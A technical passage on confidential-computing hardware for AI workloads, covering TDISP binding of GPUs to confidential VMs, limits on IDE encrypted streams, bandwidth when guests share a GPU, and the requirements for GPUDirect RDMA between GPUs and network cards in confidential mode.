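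Direct access makes that copy faster but ties the guest more closely to one GPU. The session and link keys belong to that GPU, and none of TDISP's four states allows a running interface to move to another. To change servers, the guest would have to save its work, release the first GPU, then check and accept a second one on the new server. For a language model, it is often easier to start a new instance of the service elsewhere and send new requests there.

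### Startup time and encrypted streams

No one appears to have published how long it takes to bind a GPU with TDISP. Measurements of similar steps suggest that the cryptography is quick. *CVM-Store* attests a confidential VM in about 188 milliseconds, and SPDM setup on a virtual device took tens of milliseconds in earlier tests. The GPU's firmware, the remote verifier and the mapping of memory could all add time.

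Loading the 70 gigabytes of weights directly saves 5.6 seconds, so direct access would save time overall on the first load if binding took less than that. Other preparation can take longer. Yin and Wang needed 10–20 seconds to set up each group of NVLink-connected B300 GPUs for a guest, and direct access wouldn't change that setup time.

Servers may also run out of encrypted streams, because each port has hardware for only a limited number of them. Linux reports how many are still available. Eight GPUs and eight network cards need 16 selective streams to the processor. Giving each GPU a direct stream to one network card adds eight more, while connecting every GPU to every network card would add 64. Even if every card supports TDISP, a server could therefore have too few streams to protect every route its software uses.

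The existing method limits how many CUDA contexts can run in confidential mode because NVIDIA's GPUs have a fixed number of secure copy channels. Direct access could remove that limit if data and commands no longer needed those channels.

### Sharing one GPU

The calculations above assume that one guest has the whole link. If four guests load models through virtual functions of the same GPU, they share the 51.6 gigabytes per second and get 12.9 each, only 29% more than the 10 gigabytes per second one guest can get through a bounce buffer. This assumes that four bounce buffers could run at full speed together, for a total of 40 gigabytes per second. Yin and Wang's highest rate with several processes was about 35 gigabytes per second, so the real gain might be a little larger.

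Guests that transfer data at different times would benefit more, because each could briefly use most of the link. The host would need to stop one guest from taking all the bandwidth, and guests could also compete for the IOMMU's cache. Today's confidential modes assign whole NVIDIA GPUs, so customers won't face this competition on those GPUs until NVIDIA allows sharing in these modes.

### Letting a network card use GPU memory

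If a guest accepts both a GPU and a network card, data sent between machines could avoid most of the detour it takes today. The simplest route still goes through main memory, where the GPU writes to a private buffer and the network card reads from it, so neither card needs direct access to the other.

Copying the 3.3-gigabyte cache to memory at 51.6 gigabytes per second and then sending it at Microsoft's rate of 50 would take 0.13 seconds, or about 0.07 seconds if the two steps overlapped. At the rate Chrapek and colleagues cite for confidential machines, the transfer would take 1.1 seconds. Most of the possible gain could therefore come before the cards can exchange data directly.

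Network traffic needs separate encryption because IDE ends at the card. A card that can encrypt network traffic at full speed can keep this rate. At 13.9 gigabytes per second, one processor core would take about 0.24 seconds to encrypt the cache.

GPUDirect RDMA goes further and skips main memory, which saves memory bandwidth and one transfer. Asad and Grunseid expect it to become possible in confidential mode if both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, but support for the basic protocol isn't sufficient. The two cards also need:

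- **The same owner.** One confidential VM must have checked and accepted both interfaces, and both must be in the Run state.
- **A protected route.** TDISP includes optional commands for binding a selective IDE stream between two devices. Any switch on the way must be able to forward its packets. Otherwise the traffic has to go up to the processor, which decrypts it, checks it and encrypts it again for the second card.
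- **Access to the right memory.** The GPU must make part of its protected memory available at addresses the network card can use. It must accept protected requests from that card and reject them from others.
- **Safe address translation.** A switch needs host physical addresses to send packets directly from one card to the other. The network card would normally get these through Address Translation Services, which the TDX Module may refuse to allow for an external device.
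- **Support in both drivers.** NVIDIA currently blocks GPUDirect RDMA in confidential mode, so its driver and firmware would have to allow it again.

The route through the processor avoids the translation problem, because the IOMMU can check every request. It adds some delay and uses bandwidth on the processor's PCI Express ports, but it keeps the data out of main memory. The direct route through a switch is faster, but the guest has to rely on the two cards to enforce rules that the IOMMU would otherwise check.
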